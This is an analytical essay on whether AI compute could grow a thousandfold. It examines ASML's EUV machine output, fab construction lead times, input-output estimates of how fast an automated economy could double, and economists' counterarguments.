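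Chipmakers need cleanrooms and lithography machines at the same time, because neither can produce chips without the other. During 2026, the expected limit on lithography capacity shifted from chipmakers' construction of fabs to ASML's production of machines. In January, ASML told analysts that its EUV shipments for the year would depend mainly on how quickly customers finished their new fabs, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). By October, it was warning that its own output would fall short in 2027 and 2028.

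Underestimating demand can also create shortages, because suppliers start expanding too late, and this can delay chips as much as a technical problem. In 2025, ASML asked its optics supplier, Zeiss, to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers ended up wanting in 2026. Shipments were therefore weak in the first half of 2026, and ASML had to make up the shortfall in the second half.

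AI used only 12% of logic wafers, so shifting wafers from other customers could provide a one-off increase of up to eightfold. If other customers kept a quarter, AI's share could rise to 75%, a factor of about six, or 2.6 doublings. AI already used 90% of packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so taking the rest would add only about a tenth.

Memory makers can also switch wafers from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind. But ordinary memory was also scarce and expensive in 2026, so AI companies would have to outbid the makers of phones, computers and servers for that capacity. Switching would also reduce the total amount of memory produced, since high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as many wafers per bit, by Chiam and colleagues' estimate.

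AI companies have since taken over much of the logic chip capacity they weren't already using, at least at 3 nanometres, where Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will account for just under 60% of TSMC's output in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 400,000 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 1.6 million a year. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that could supply about 29 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year if no other customer received any wafers.

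By contrast, the 275 EUV machines installed at the time could support almost 80 gigawatts a year on Patel's figures. But most of them are in fabs that make memory, or logic chips on other processes. Using them for Rubin chips would require converting production lines and having enough memory and packaging to match. The 3-nanometre figure is therefore the more useful upper bound for 2026, though shortages of memory or packaging could keep output below it.

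### EUV machines for a thousandfold increase

Patel's figure of 20 gigawatts a year is a rough starting point for estimating what a thousandfold increase in production would take. If chips stayed the same, factories would have to make 20,000 gigawatts of them a year. At 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, that would take 70,000 machines, about 250 times as many as chipmakers had in early 2026. The multiple is 250 rather than 1,000 because AI used only about a quarter of the existing machines, while all 70,000 would make AI chips. Making chips for phones and computers would take more machines, and counting data centres outside the United States would raise the total further.

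If ASML built 110 machines a year, the pace it was investigating for 2028, it would take more than 600 years to deliver them. The result depends mostly on how fast its yearly output grows. Starting from 65 machines in 2026 and assuming that chipmakers retire none, the total would reach 70,000 at these dates:

| Yearly growth in ASML's output | Date of the 70,000th machine |
|---|---|
| 30% | Early 2048 |
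| 50% | Mid-2041 |
| 100% | Early 2036 |

In the 30% case, ASML would be building about 16,000 machines a year by 2047, nearly 250 times its output in 2026.

A thousandfold increase in deployed compute would require a smaller increase in yearly production, because chips accumulate. If slower growth raised the ratio of installed chips to yearly output 2.2-fold, production would have to rise only about 450-fold, which would take roughly 32,000 machines.

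The 70,000 machines would cost about $24 trillion at the price Patel gave, a small part of the total. Building data centres for 20,000 gigawatts of new chips at $50 billion per gigawatt would cost $1,000 trillion a year, about eight times the world's economic output in 2026. With today's chips and prices, the rest of the economy would have to expand enormously along with chipmaking.

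## Estimating how fast an automated industry could double

How quickly the rest of the economy could expand depends on how fast factories could build more factories once AI and robots did all the work. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought put the doubling time at about a year, and Binder reached a similar estimate a year later. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a collaborator with suggesting one of their two methods, and Davidson commented on Binder's series before publication.

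### Gains from directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar expect output to rise before robots can replace manual workers. AI could follow each worker through a phone camera or other sensors, advise on every step of a job, and plan the work of whole factories. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, once:

| Factor | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2-fold | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
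| Better-run firms | 3-fold | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2-fold | Office workers switch to manual jobs |

The threefold factor for better-run firms looks too high. US data cited in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* show that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread between plants comes from things AI could improve, such as management and the use of information technology. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. Binder therefore allowed a gain of only 10% to 12%. With that gain instead, the three factors multiply to about 4.4.

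Even that assumes better-directed workers have enough machines and materials, and in chipmaking machines are the scarce input. By Patel's figures, an EUV machine already runs 90% of the time, so perfect management could increase its running hours by at most a ninth.

### Two quick estimates of the doubling time

For the next stage, in which robots do all physical work, Davidson and Hadshar compared the value of what factories make with the value of the factories. US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If everything they made were new buildings and equipment, they would match the existing stock in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years. (The published note prints billions for trillions and turns the ratio upside down, but its answer of about two years is right.)

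The calculation leaves out human labour, which accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing equipment. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than offset this, and that better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

They omit two details that have opposite effects on the doubling time. New factories would help build the next ones, so growth would compound. At a continuously compounded rate of 2.6 ÷ 5.4 = 0.48 a year, the stock would double in ln 2 ÷ 0.48 = 1.4 years. But old equipment wears out. If 7% of it needed replacing each year, the rate would fall to 0.41 and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years.

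Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a study of how AI could compress decades of change into a few years, put the annual return on a robot at 200%, which would repay the cost in six months. Binder assumed a $30,000 robot would replace a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, which would repay the cost in six weeks.

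These payback times are much shorter than a realistic doubling time. A robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the maker spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots had to double in one year, the new factories would have to earn back their cost in that year, and the charge would be ten times as high. A doubling in five months would also require companies to build factories in weeks, while most now take one to two years. For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They give this method less weight than the first.

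The appendix of their note ends with a less precise estimate of the doubling time, "on the order of a few years", which fits recent experience better. Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was strong, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### Learning curves and the speed of living things

Goods usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. If robots and the machines that make them cost half as much, the same output buys twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable data for robots, so they collected estimates from other industries of how many times production must double before costs halve.

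| Industry | Doublings of production that halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, without raw data) | 1 |

They concluded that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. The effect on a thousandfold increase is large. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time then halves in steps:

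| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

This calculation treats all physical capital as if it improved like robots. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so experience with them could double quickly. Builders and steelmakers already have far more experience, so doubling it would take longer at first. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories, machines or infrastructure with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest. This constraint appears to matter a great deal in Binder's model, where robots account for only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy and construction for almost 20%. Making both robots and compute free would raise that economy's growth rate by less than a tenth, so costs would have to fall in construction, metals and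 machinery too.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the shortest doubling time robots might eventually reach. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days at 29°C and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of a little over a day. Rats can double in about six weeks. These cases show that complicated things with brains can copy themselves quickly, so Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for robots is days or weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that evolution cannot favor a short-term disadvantage for the sake of infrastructure that would allow faster reproduction later, whereas engineers can choose to build such infrastructure.

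However, flies can't make steel or lithography machines, and they don't have to build their own food supply, whereas an industry has to copy its power plants as well as its robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. The panel needs ten days to generate the energy used to make it, and an economy that ran on such panels could not grow faster than they could supply the energy to make more panels. The biological comparison is therefore no guide to the first ten doublings, which would mostly use equipment similar to today's.

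### Calculating growth from input-output tables

Binder used input-output tables, which are government records of purchases between industries. An imaginary economy with two industries shows how to get a growth rate from such tables. Each machine can work in a steel mill, where it makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, or in a machine shop, where it turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. An owner of 100 machines gets the fastest growth by putting 50 in each. The mills then make 500 tonnes of steel a year, which the shops turn into 50 new machines. The stock of machines therefore grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 years.

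With 80 machines in the shops and 20 in the mills, most of the shops would have no steel, and the industry would build only 20 new machines a year. No other mix can beat an even split for long. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the best possible growth rate would fall to 0.4.

For a real economy, the same balance is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists every industry's yearly output. For each dollar of an industry's output, the table *A* gives the materials and services the industry uses up, *D* gives the equipment it must replace, and *B* gives the equipment and buildings it needs in place. The largest *g* that balances the equation is the maximum self-reproduction rate, and the matching *x* is the mix of industries that achieves it.

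*The AI Industrial Explosion* applied this method to 398 industries in the US tables for 2017. Binder combined the tables with government data on about $34 trillion of equipment and buildings, including roads, water systems and public power plants. The model has no foreign trade, and households initially consume nothing. Binder then added a robot industry and a compute industry to replace workers.

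The results depend on how intensively factories use their equipment. At what the US Census Bureau calls emergency utilisation, plants run day and night, as in wartime, stopping only for maintenance and tool changes. The theoretical maximum is 168 hours a week with no stops. Binder expects utilisation in a robot economy to fall between the two. Each row in the table below adds another cost to those above it.

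| Cost added | Emergency: growth rate per year | Emergency: doubling time (years) | 168 hours a week: growth rate per year | 168 hours a week: doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1.38 | 0.5 |
| Robots and compute | 0.79 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
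| Consumption by households | 0.32 | 2.2 | 0.57 | 1.2 |

Replacing workers costs little in this model. A $30,000 robot body can do the physical work of about four full-time employees, and one server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, provides enough computing power to replace the mental work of 130. If robots cost ten times as much and the work needed ten times as much compute, the growth rate at emergency utilisation would fall to 0.46 per year, a doubling every 1.5 years. The compute figure uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second could match a human brain, but Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At a hundred times the central estimate, which Binder did not test, replacing each worker would take about $330,000 of data-centre equipment instead of $3,300.

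To account for costlier mining, Binder doubled the equipment that mines and wells need per dollar of output. The doubling allows for poorer ores and part of the cost of moving away from fossil fuels, but a fully electric economy would grow more slowly.

Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. If new machines take *L* years to start work, the growth rate satisfies *g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*), where *r* is the rate without delays. In the two-industry economy, where *r* is 0.5, a half-year delay lowers *g* to 0.41 and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.28. With the two-year delay, making every machine twice as productive would raise *g* only from 0.28 to 0.43.

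Binder assumed average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders use materials gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction. With a two-year average delay for buildings, the rate before the extra mining costs would be 0.48, which still means doubling in under a year and a half. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimated a separate delay for each industry and got a rate of 0.68, close to the 0.63 from the simpler method under otherwise equal assumptions. But an average hides slow industries, so a separate test is needed to determine whether chip fabs are slow enough to invalidate the result.

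Household consumption has the largest effect. Binder used a standard formula for how much a society would choose to save, *g* = (λ − ρ) ÷ η, where λ is the maximum self-reproduction rate, ρ is how much less people value consumption a year from now, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The results in the table fit ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5, since (0.59 − 0.1) ÷ 1.5 is about 0.33.

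That formula assumes people reinvest more than half of net output, which is what remains after replacing worn-out equipment. Binder notes that Americans now consume about four-fifths of output and that most of the remainder replaces old equipment. If an automated economy reinvested only a fifth of its net output, it would grow at about 0.12 a year and double in six years. Binder thinks competition would push saving up. If two countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would have more than twice its output after two years.

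### Comparing the two estimates

With free labour and today's working hours, Binder estimates a rate of 0.61 a year, while Davidson and Hadshar's manufacturing figures imply 0.48. Binder subtracted wear and counted the mines, power plants and construction firms that support the factories, which should lower the rate, but also chose the best mix of industries, which raises it. The two results are close enough to rule out a large arithmetic error in either.

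Results for other countries are similar. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using a coarser set of 45 industries. Binder excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data. Results for the remaining countries ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with a mean of 0.54.

All these calculations assume that machines can do every job in mining, construction, manufacturing and maintenance. Binder also assumes that the economy has already shifted to making machines, which would take several years. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17% and construction from 4.7% to almost 20%. Binder's estimate therefore applies to the later years of an industrial explosion, not its first year.

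With delays included, a growth rate of 0.59 multiplies output by 1.8 each year, close to the 1.85-fold annual growth in wafer area needed to sustain the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in compute. When household consumption is included, output grows only 1.38-fold a year. So even a fully automated economy would struggle to sustain that growth in compute unless its owners reinvested nearly everything, gave chipmaking a rising share of investment, or found better ways to make things.

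### Better production methods

A later part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* explores better methods. An economy without workers needs no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Removing these and using the shortest delays that builders have achieved gives a rate of 0.88, or a doubling in nine and a half months. Binder is most confident about this change.

He then added better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and methods that use more labour and fewer machines. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year, because it is a negligible part of the total for almost all of its working life. All four changes together gave 1.28 to 1.41.

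Old production methods could help too. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the equipment needed per unit of output. The maximum self-reproduction rate of the US economy has therefore more than halved since 1947. When Binder ran the model using the fastest method available across five years for each of 97 comparable industries, and added three of the other improvements, the rate reached 1.69 to 1.84.

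Binder's central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This range depends partly on guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, which aren't based on measurements. The labour estimates come from how firms responded to small changes in wages, but Binder's model applies them to a fall of over 90% in the cost of labour. A doubling time of about ten months is much better supported than one of four months.

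Other estimates also cluster around a year. A reader of the series had separately calculated that a machine shop with human staff could copy its own equipment in about a year. Running the shop all day and using shorter-lived equipment shortened that time, and shrinking every machine fivefold cut it to about five weeks, because small machines can work faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that Epoch AI, working from the supply of robot parts, found doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established types of robot and judged that factories could make 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. The machine-shop calculation leaves out the mines and power plants that supply the shop, and Epoch AI's covers only robots, so neither confirms that a whole economy could double in a year.

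### Why economists expect less

Most economists do not forecast such rapid growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), it included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which AI progresses rapidly by 2030. The paper's academic version reports that, without assuming rapid progress, the median member of every group expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year.

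In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the median economist forecast growth of 3.3% a year by 2030 and 3.5% by 2050, while the AI experts forecast 3.7% and 5.3%. An economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5% annual growth and in about 13 years at 5.3%.

Binder argues that such forecasts amount to predicting that full automation will not happen. The survey only partly supports this. Its rapid scenario does not automate everything, but it comes close, and the experts disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

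Some of the gap arises because Binder counts physical output, while economists forecast gross domestic product (GDP), which weights goods by their prices. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity", partly because new goods keep changing what it measures. If machine-made goods became so cheap that they made up only 5% of spending, doubling their quantity in a year would add about 3.5 percentage points to GDP growth. But GDP also counts investment, which would be half or more of output in Binder's economy, so the choice of measure can't explain most of the gap.

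The more important disagreement is about tasks that machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, modelled an economy that automates tasks gradually. In their model, growth speeds up very slowly, because doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. Output still depends on the tasks that people perform, even when machines do most of the work. Holden Karnofsky, who started the project that led to Binder's series, conceded much of this point in *Weak point in most important century*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He accepted that automating almost everything could have far less effect than automating everything.

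Binder replies that workers would move to the tasks that remain, so if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. By then, AI would probably have learned the last tasks. This is a good answer for an economy that needs to grow several-fold, but a 20-fold increase is only 4.3 doublings. A thousandfold increase would require people's share of the work to fall to a thousandth, unless the human workforce also grew or became more productive.

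Workers would also need the right skills. A displaced office worker could learn to pour concrete much sooner than to polish mirrors for an EUV machine. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives each skill its own limited supply of workers and studies physical tasks that the economy cannot grow without. When compute is limited, people can keep such tasks because automating them would take too much compute. When compute is unlimited, people keep them only if at least one is impossible to automate at all. The limited-compute case fits the early years of an industrial explosion better, since chips would still be scarce.

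Economic theory allows explosive growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) analyses an economy that accumulates both capital and data about how to do tasks. If output is proportional to capital, reinvesting a fixed share of output gives a constant growth rate. But if more output also produces data that make capital more productive, the growth rate keeps rising. In this model, the economy can automate everything and its output can become infinite within a finite time, even though each extra piece of data helps less than the last. Real output cannot become infinite, so the result shows that growth could accelerate, but not how many years that would take or where it would stop.

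### Demand, hidden shortages and regulation

A common objection is that factories will not keep doubling without people to buy what they make. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. Demand for further growth would have to come from new goods, military competition or investment for its own sake. The buyers of compute, however, would be AI developers and the companies that use their systems, so weak demand for cars or houses would not necessarily stop chip production from growing.

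Sector averages are a more serious weakness. The model has 398 industries, but the data on their equipment needs cover only about 70 broader groups. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore gives each industry its group's average, which treats a chip fab as needing no more equipment per dollar of output than a typical electronics plant. Binder's results suggest that averaging does not inflate the growth rate. The paper's transition model gives a free-labour rate of 0.57 when the US economy is divided into only 71 industries, slightly below the 0.61 from 398. But this comparison only tests average costs. Neither version would show a shortage of EUV machines, which make up a tiny share of the economy's costs and come from a single supplier.

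Governments might also slow or ban automation. Binder answers that an automated industry could grow almost anywhere, so if one country banned it, its rivals would still get richer and stronger. He thinks a few years of slow adoption matter little because nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. They matter more to a forecast of when compute will reach a particular level, because they push that date back by the same number of years.

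In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. Forethought, which published the interview, summarised the result as industry doubling roughly every year, even under heavy regulation. A reader who reposted it commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair because input-output tables contain no information about what voters, companies or governments will choose. Binder's argument about competition is also weaker for chips than for steel or robots, because governments can cut rivals off from the few firms that make leading-edge chips, as the United States did with Huawei.

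## Testing whether chip fabs could keep pace

The small number of firms that can make leading-edge chips also affects how fast production could grow. Binder's growth rates include construction delays, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same delay to every building, so in its model a leading-edge fab takes no longer to build than a warehouse. Real fabs take years to build, and expanding the supply of the machines inside them also takes years.

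### The dispute over a chip bottleneck

The reader who raised this problem under Binder's first post still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder thought chips would remain a small part of the capital even under pessimistic cost assumptions, so a larger chip sector could offset the long lead times.

Binder's figures support the point about size. In the fastest-growing version of the economy, data centres produce 0.5% of output. They need about $3 of equipment and buildings for each dollar of yearly revenue, and chips account for roughly half of that. If the stock of chips grew as fast as that economy, at 0.79 a year, and a fifth of it needed replacing each year, data-centre chips would take about 0.7% of output. If chips cost eight times as much, they would take about 6%. These shares would stay the same if compute and the economy both grew a thousandfold.

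The reader, who doubted that money alone could expand the sector so quickly, replied that chips might become the bottleneck only after the fourth doubling. Another reader suggested that EUV production might be hard to expand quickly, but that production of older types of chip would be much easier to expand. Older chips might be enough to control many robots and machines, but they would be less useful to AI developers who want as much compute as possible.

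### The cost of delay

Suppose chip capacity doubles every year and a new fab takes three years to deliver. The fabs that builders start today will open when total capacity is eight times as large, so builders must start eight times as much capacity as they are finishing. In general, if capacity doubles every *T* years and a project takes *L* years, builders must start 2^(*L*/*T*) times as much capacity as they are finishing. The capacity under construction is then 2^(*L*/*T*) − 1 times the capacity in operation.

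| Lead time | Started ÷ finished, doubling yearly | Under construction ÷ operating, doubling yearly | Started ÷ finished, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 years | 8 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 5 years | 32 | 31 | 5.7 |

Spending would rise less than eightfold, because builders pay for a fab as they build it. If they spread the cost of each fab evenly over three years, their yearly spending is (2³ − 1) ÷ (3 × ln 2), or 3.4, times the cost of the fabs that open that year.

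The chip industry could probably afford this. The host of Patel's interview pointed out that TSMC had invested about $100 billion over three years, and that Nvidia was taking in about $160 billion a year from chips that used only a small fraction of that investment. So as far as money is concerned, Binder is right that a larger sector can offset long lead times.

However, the formula describes a sector that has already been doubling for years. Chipmaking would have to reach that pace first, and if a fab takes three years to build, spending more won't open it sooner. Suppose the rest of industry starts doubling every year, while chip capacity keeps growing 26% a year until the first newly ordered fabs open. The number of EUV machines would grow at roughly that 26% rate if ASML kept expanding by 30% a year. After three years, the rest of industry would be eight times as large, but chip capacity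 would only have doubled. If chip capacity then also doubled every year, it would stay two years behind the rest of industry.

With a five-year lead time, the chip sector would be 3.3 years behind, and with a one-year lead time, eight months. The delay is about two-thirds of the lead time in both cases. It occurs once rather than at every doubling, provided that the sector's suppliers can expand as fast as it does.

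### Deciding to build

Chipmakers would also have to order this capacity before they knew whether the chips would sell. A company that starts building eight times as much capacity as it is finishing is betting that demand will grow eightfold before the new fabs open. If demand lagged by a year, half of its capacity would be idle.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, attributes chipmakers' caution to long lead times, high capital costs and a history of booms and busts, including losses from building too much when customers exaggerated their needs (CNAS, 2026). Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* traces the shortage of TSMC's chips to the company's past investment. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that cloud companies had begun working on their power supply five or six years earlier and now saw TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck.

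The caution grows along the supply chain. Patel said that when AI developers know how much they need, Nvidia prepares for somewhat less, and some of its suppliers prepare for half. If each of four companies in a chain prepared for 80% of what its customer planned, the last would build 41% of the capacity needed to meet the original customer's plan.

Customers can make expansion less risky by committing early. Nvidia obtained much of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by signing orders it could not cancel, well before Google and Amazon did. If ASML's customers turn their interest in machines for 2029 and 2030 into binding orders, ASML and its suppliers will have more reason to build early. AI could also improve demand forecasts, though it would have trouble predicting the effects of its own progress.

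### Lead times from mirror to finished chip

An EUV machine has four main parts: Cymer's light source, a stage that holds the mask, a stage that holds the wafer, and a set of optics. ASML makes the mask stage in Wilton, Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. As the machine prints, the two stages accelerate in opposite directions at about 9 g, yet they must stay aligned to within a few nanometres. Patel said the whole supply chain includes more than ten thousand suppliers.

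Each machine contains about 18 mirrors or similar optical parts, so the 65 machines that ASML could build in 2026 would need about 1,200. A tiny error in a mirror's curve or coating can ruin the image. Patel described making these parts as artisanal work and guessed that Zeiss employs fewer than a thousand people to do it, all highly specialised. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, and reassembles and retests it there.

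An engineer who develops AI systems at a Samsung fab in the United States estimated that assembling a machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine months including installation. Increasing the number of machines takes longer. ASML underestimated demand for its immersion machines in 2025 and needed until the second half of 2026 to make up the shortfall in optics. In October 2026, ASML was looking mainly for extra capacity for 2028 and later, which suggests that it could add little more capacity for 2027. It had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

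| Stage | Time today | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| More optics from existing plants | At least 6 months | Polishing, coating and measuring mirrors |
| More EUV machines than planned | Over a year | Expanding many suppliers together |
| Assembling one EUV machine | 4–5 months | Precise assembly and testing |
| Installing it in a fab | 4–6 months | Reassembly and more testing |
| Building a fab | 2–3 years | Construction, cleanrooms and equipment |
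| Reaching full output | 1–2 years | Installing more machines and raising yield |
| Processing a wafer | 12 weeks to over 6 months | Hundreds of repeated steps |
| Testing and packaging | 9–12 weeks | Sawing, joining and checking chips |

The last four rows add up to between three and a half and almost six years from the decision to build a fab to a full flow of finished chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years for building a fab, a range that probably includes part of the time needed to reach full output.

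Some of these waits overlap, because a chipmaker can order machines while builders work on the fab. But if the machine suppliers need new factories too, their delays can exceed the fab's. Suppose a new mirror plant takes two years, and ASML then needs nine months to assemble and install each machine. The machines would be ready after two years and nine months, about when a fab ordered on the same day would be finished. Cutting fab construction to six months would then save no time, because the building would stand empty until the machines arrived.

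AI companies have avoided many of these delays by using existing fabs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) very roughly estimated that Nvidia's data-centre chips used 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023. It warned that larger orders would eventually require new fabs, which take three to five years to build. By 2025 the four largest designers used about 450,000 leading-edge wafers, based on Epoch AI's estimate of their share. The 2023 estimate covers only Nvidia, so the figures are not fully comparable, but they show how quickly AI chip production can grow by taking over existing capacity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects chip supply to be sufficient for the largest training runs to keep growing at the current pace until 2030, partly because leading companies can take a large share of the chips. After that, a thousandfold increase in total compute would still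 require new fabs.

### Design, planning and fault analysis

AI could speed up the office work of building and running a fab long before robots can build one. It could design buildings, schedule deliveries, write the software that controls machines and search production data for the causes of defects. The Samsung engineer thought such systems could do some engineering tasks 100 to 1,000 times faster than people. AI could also improve training for technicians. Their entry-level courses take eight to ten weeks, and full qualifications can take two years.

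Chipmakers already use computers for much of this work. Nvidia reports that its hardware and software speed up computational lithography by as much as 25 times. Computational lithography calculates mask patterns that will still print correctly after light has spread and distorted them. At that rate, a calculation that took two weeks would take about 13 hours. Jeff Wu, a director at TSMC, said that Nvidia's tools would also speed up the development of new processes by simulating them at lower cost. But Nvidia sells the tools, and its figure, even if accurate, applies to only one calculation. A wafer made with the new mask would still spend about 12 weeks or longer in the fab.

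Chip design firms could probably also bring new products into mass production faster if they were willing to spend more than currently makes economic sense. Negele reached this conclusion in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* after examining the steps between a finished processor design and mass production on an existing process. This would get better chips into existing fabs sooner, but it would not add any fabs.

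Fault analysis can directly increase output by raising yield, but yield cannot exceed 100%. If 75% of a fab's chips already work, perfect yield would increase its output by only a third, which is less than half a doubling.

### Construction, installation and repair

Robots could save more time, because building a fab takes so much physical work, which they could do around the clock. They could also reduce the cost. According to McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity—but barriers to scale remain*, labour, from preparing the site to connecting the machines, makes up a large part of the initial cost, and an hour of it costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Asia.

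The Samsung engineer thought robots would help little, because leading-edge fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repairs. Better repairs might raise output by less than 1%. A robot that put the wrong seal into an expensive machine could cause enormous losses, so chipmakers would test robots for months before using them. This argument is sensible for existing fabs, but most of a thousandfold increase would come from new ones. Robots could help build those by pouring foundations, installing pipes and making the machines, even if they never worked in a finished cleanroom.

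Human crews have built some factories much faster than they build fabs. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews could finish ordinary factory buildings in three to six months. A fab also needs very clean air, a supply of pure chemicals and hundreds or thousands of specialised machines, so a more cautious assumption is a year for construction and installation, which is less than half the time it takes today.

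Shortages of trained workers slow current projects. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* warns that a lack of engineers, technicians and operators could delay production at new American factories. Robots could fill some of these jobs, and AI could direct less experienced people in others. Even if a company saved a year of construction this way, it would still have to get the fab working.

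### Trial runs and physical limits

Leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years of trial production to raise their yield, according to the Samsung engineer. A small change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and no simulation yet captures all such interactions. Some faults appear only when a fab processes around 1,000 wafers a day. AI could find the cause of a defect within minutes, but engineers would still have to make more wafers to check whether the fix worked.

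The minimum delay depends on how many corrections must be made in sequence. If a fab needs three successive rounds and wafers take 12 weeks in each, the runs alone take 36 weeks. Fabs can test many settings at the same time, so AI might learn enough from each batch to need fewer rounds. Fabs could also move test wafers to the front of every queue, which would slow normal production somewhat, but those wafers would still need time to go through hundreds of steps.

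A chipmaker could avoid many of these trials by copying a fab that already works. The same machines, chemicals and settings would still need testing, but engineers would know what yield to expect and how earlier fabs had reached it. But copying gives up some technical progress. AI 2027 assumed that performance per unit of chip area would rise 1.35-fold a year, which multiplies compute by almost 2.5 over three years. Fabs that kept an old process would lose the part of this gain that comes from better manufacturing, though they could still use better chip designs.

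Other physical delays are shorter. Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment may need to run continuously for weeks or months before faults appear. Builders can do other work in the meantime. Mirror making is harder to judge, because demand has never been high enough to justify mass production. Making a thousand times as many of today's chips would require 70,000 EUV machines, which would use about 1.3 million mirrors at 18 per machine. Manufacturers could develop automated polishing and measurement for a market of that size, but designing and testing an automated plant would take time.

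Inventing a replacement for EUV would probably take longer than copying it. Patel noted that ASML had working EUV machines in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to make them reliable and fast enough for mass production. AI might shorten the search for a new design, but a new machine must run reliably for a long time before a factory can use it.

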